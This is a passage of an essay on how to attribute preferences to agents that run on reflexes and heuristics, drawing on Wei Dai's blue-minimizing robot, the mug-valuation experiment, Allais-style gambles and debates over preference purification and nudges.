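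But she doesn't trust every goal people profess. Sheila says she wants a job, isn't trying very hard to get one, and lives on money she borrows from her friends. It would suit her to believe that she wants a job, because her friends are then more likely to keep lending. Joe and Sheila both fail to do what they say they want, so their failures alone can't show which of them means it. We would learn more by offering each of them an easy way to overcome the problem. If Joe gladly agrees to study in a room without a window, and Sheila finds a reason not to attend an interview a friend has arranged, we have some evidence that only Joe has the goal.

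Alexander is sceptical even about the goals that people approve of. Someone may say that helping others is the most important thing in life, yet give away much less than half her income. A commenter objected that if people don't really have goals, and we only pretend they do for convenience, then their beliefs are equally doubtful. Anyone who argues that people have no goals is also trying to find out the truth, which is a goal about beliefs. Another commenter replied that we should drop any definition of "having goals" that excludes human beings.

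This is a good objection to denying that people have any goals, since we explain what people do by attributing beliefs and goals together. But it doesn't apply to a single urge or reflex. We can say that the flinch behind glass contains neither a belief nor a preference while accepting that the person who flinches has plenty of both.

### What does a mistaken robot want?

Even an agent that clearly represents a goal may not have a preference about anything real. In the discussion of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai asked what the simple robot in his own example wants. The robot shoots to get rid of the blue cells in its grid-like model of the world, but the real world contains no such cells.

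One commenter answered that the robot wants whatever leaves the fewest blue cells in its model, and that this probably doesn't correspond to any coherent goal for the real world. Another thought the robot wanted to avoid seeing blue, so it would shoot out its own camera if it could. That conclusion doesn't follow from Dai's description, because a robot that thinks the world is a coloured grid may not know it has a camera.

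A third reply was that the question doesn't matter for the robot, which has no interest in the answer, but that people do care what they really want and can think about it. The commenter would answer a question like Dai's by saying that he had some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. He therefore thinks we should find out what people value by asking whatever part of them can reflect on it, instead of inferring it from what they do automatically. Dai summed this up as the view that our values come from our being philosophers rather than from our pursuing outcomes.

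Other commenters objected that philosophical intuitions differ much more from person to person than basic desires do, so people's values might have little in common. They added that someone could program the robot to say that a wiser version of itself should decide, and it would then go back to shooting at blue things.

An agent's answer isn't enough by itself to show what it wants. The talking robot's speech about wisdom has no effect on its laser, so we have no reason to think the speech describes what it wants. People's reflections do sometimes change what they do. A beginner who decides that ducking is dangerous will still duck in the next round, but she may sign up for months of training to stop. Her decision guides her when she has time to act on it, which is good evidence that she means it.

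### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

Economists who advise governments often appeal to a wiser version of the person too. When someone's choices are inconsistent, these economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. This is called preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices.

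In an experiment with coffee mugs, some students chose between a mug and various amounts of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others first received a mug for free and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same amounts. Their median valuation was $7.12. Both groups could go home with a mug or with the money, so the difference seems irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

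A similar problem arises with gambles. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble that pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.1, $500,000 with probability 0.89, and otherwise nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 0.1 chance of $2,500,000 to a 0.11 chance of $500,000. If nothing has utility 0, the first preference means that

u(500,000) > 0.1 × u(2,500,000) + 0.89 × u(500,000),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.1 × u(2,500,000). The second preference means exactly the opposite. Expected utility theory implies that one of the two preferences should change, but not which one.

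Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", want to help people choose better by their own standards. They describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. But in their cafeteria example, customers take whatever is displayed most prominently, and Thaler and Sunstein say such customers have no well-formed preferences for the manager to respect. It is hard to see how more attention or self-control would uncover well-formed preferences if the customers have none.

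Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) also complain in *On the Econ within* that nobody explains how the inner agent thinks. They say economists use psychology to explain the mistakes but assume that the inner agent is rational. One of their targets is the philosopher Daniel Hausman, from whom they borrow the term "preference purification", though they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

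*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. The purified preferences can then be a standard for judging her choices even if no hidden agent already holds them. This seems to answer the complaint about psychology, but consistency alone doesn't determine which valuation an adviser should use. A person could make her valuations of the mug fit together by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or something in between.

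A woman's flinch behind glass is easier to judge than the price someone puts on a mug. We can call the flinch a mistake because it conflicts with what she herself thinks and wants, without supposing that there is a more rational self inside her.

### No preference, a local one, or an endorsed one

We have three main options for an agent that runs on heuristics. We could say that it has no preference, that it has a local preference that holds only in the situations that trigger the heuristic, or that it has the preference it would endorse on reflection.

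| Case | No preference | Local preference | Endorsed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flinching behind glass | The flinch doesn't show what she wants | To get away from the fist while she can see it | To stay where she is |
| A cookie during a diet | He has an urge and nothing more | To eat the cookie while it is in front of him | To keep to the diet |
| Pricing a mug | The mug has no definite value to her | A higher price when selling than when choosing | Whatever price she would settle on, if any |
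| Wei Dai's robot | It wants nothing in the real world | Fewer blue cells in its grid | None, because it can't reflect |

We shouldn't attribute a preference to someone because of a simple reflex. Doing so doesn't improve our prediction of the movement, and it might lead us to protect people from things that only make them flinch. The case for attributing a preference is stronger when someone on a diet is tempted by a cookie, because they can weigh the cookie against other things and may walk across the room to get it.

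Local preferences are usually the best guide to what someone will do next. Calling them preferences stretches our definition, since they hold in only some of the situations where the person might choose. They are also a poor guide to helping someone. A friend who acted on all of a dieter's local preferences would buy him cookies whenever they passed a bakery, and he would regret it afterwards.

What someone would endorse on reflection is usually a better guide to how to help her, but reflection doesn't always give a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Thinking hard about her values may also change them, as Ngo's account of value systematization suggests, so her answer may partly reflect a preference she has just acquired. And if she has never considered whether she minds a well-padded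 glove landing harmlessly on her nose, she may not yet have a view.

In cases like that, it is better to let the fighter choose than to act on a guess. A coach who wonders whether to train away her flinch can tell her how ducking hurts her performance in the ring, ask what she wants, and see whether she keeps turning up to practise.
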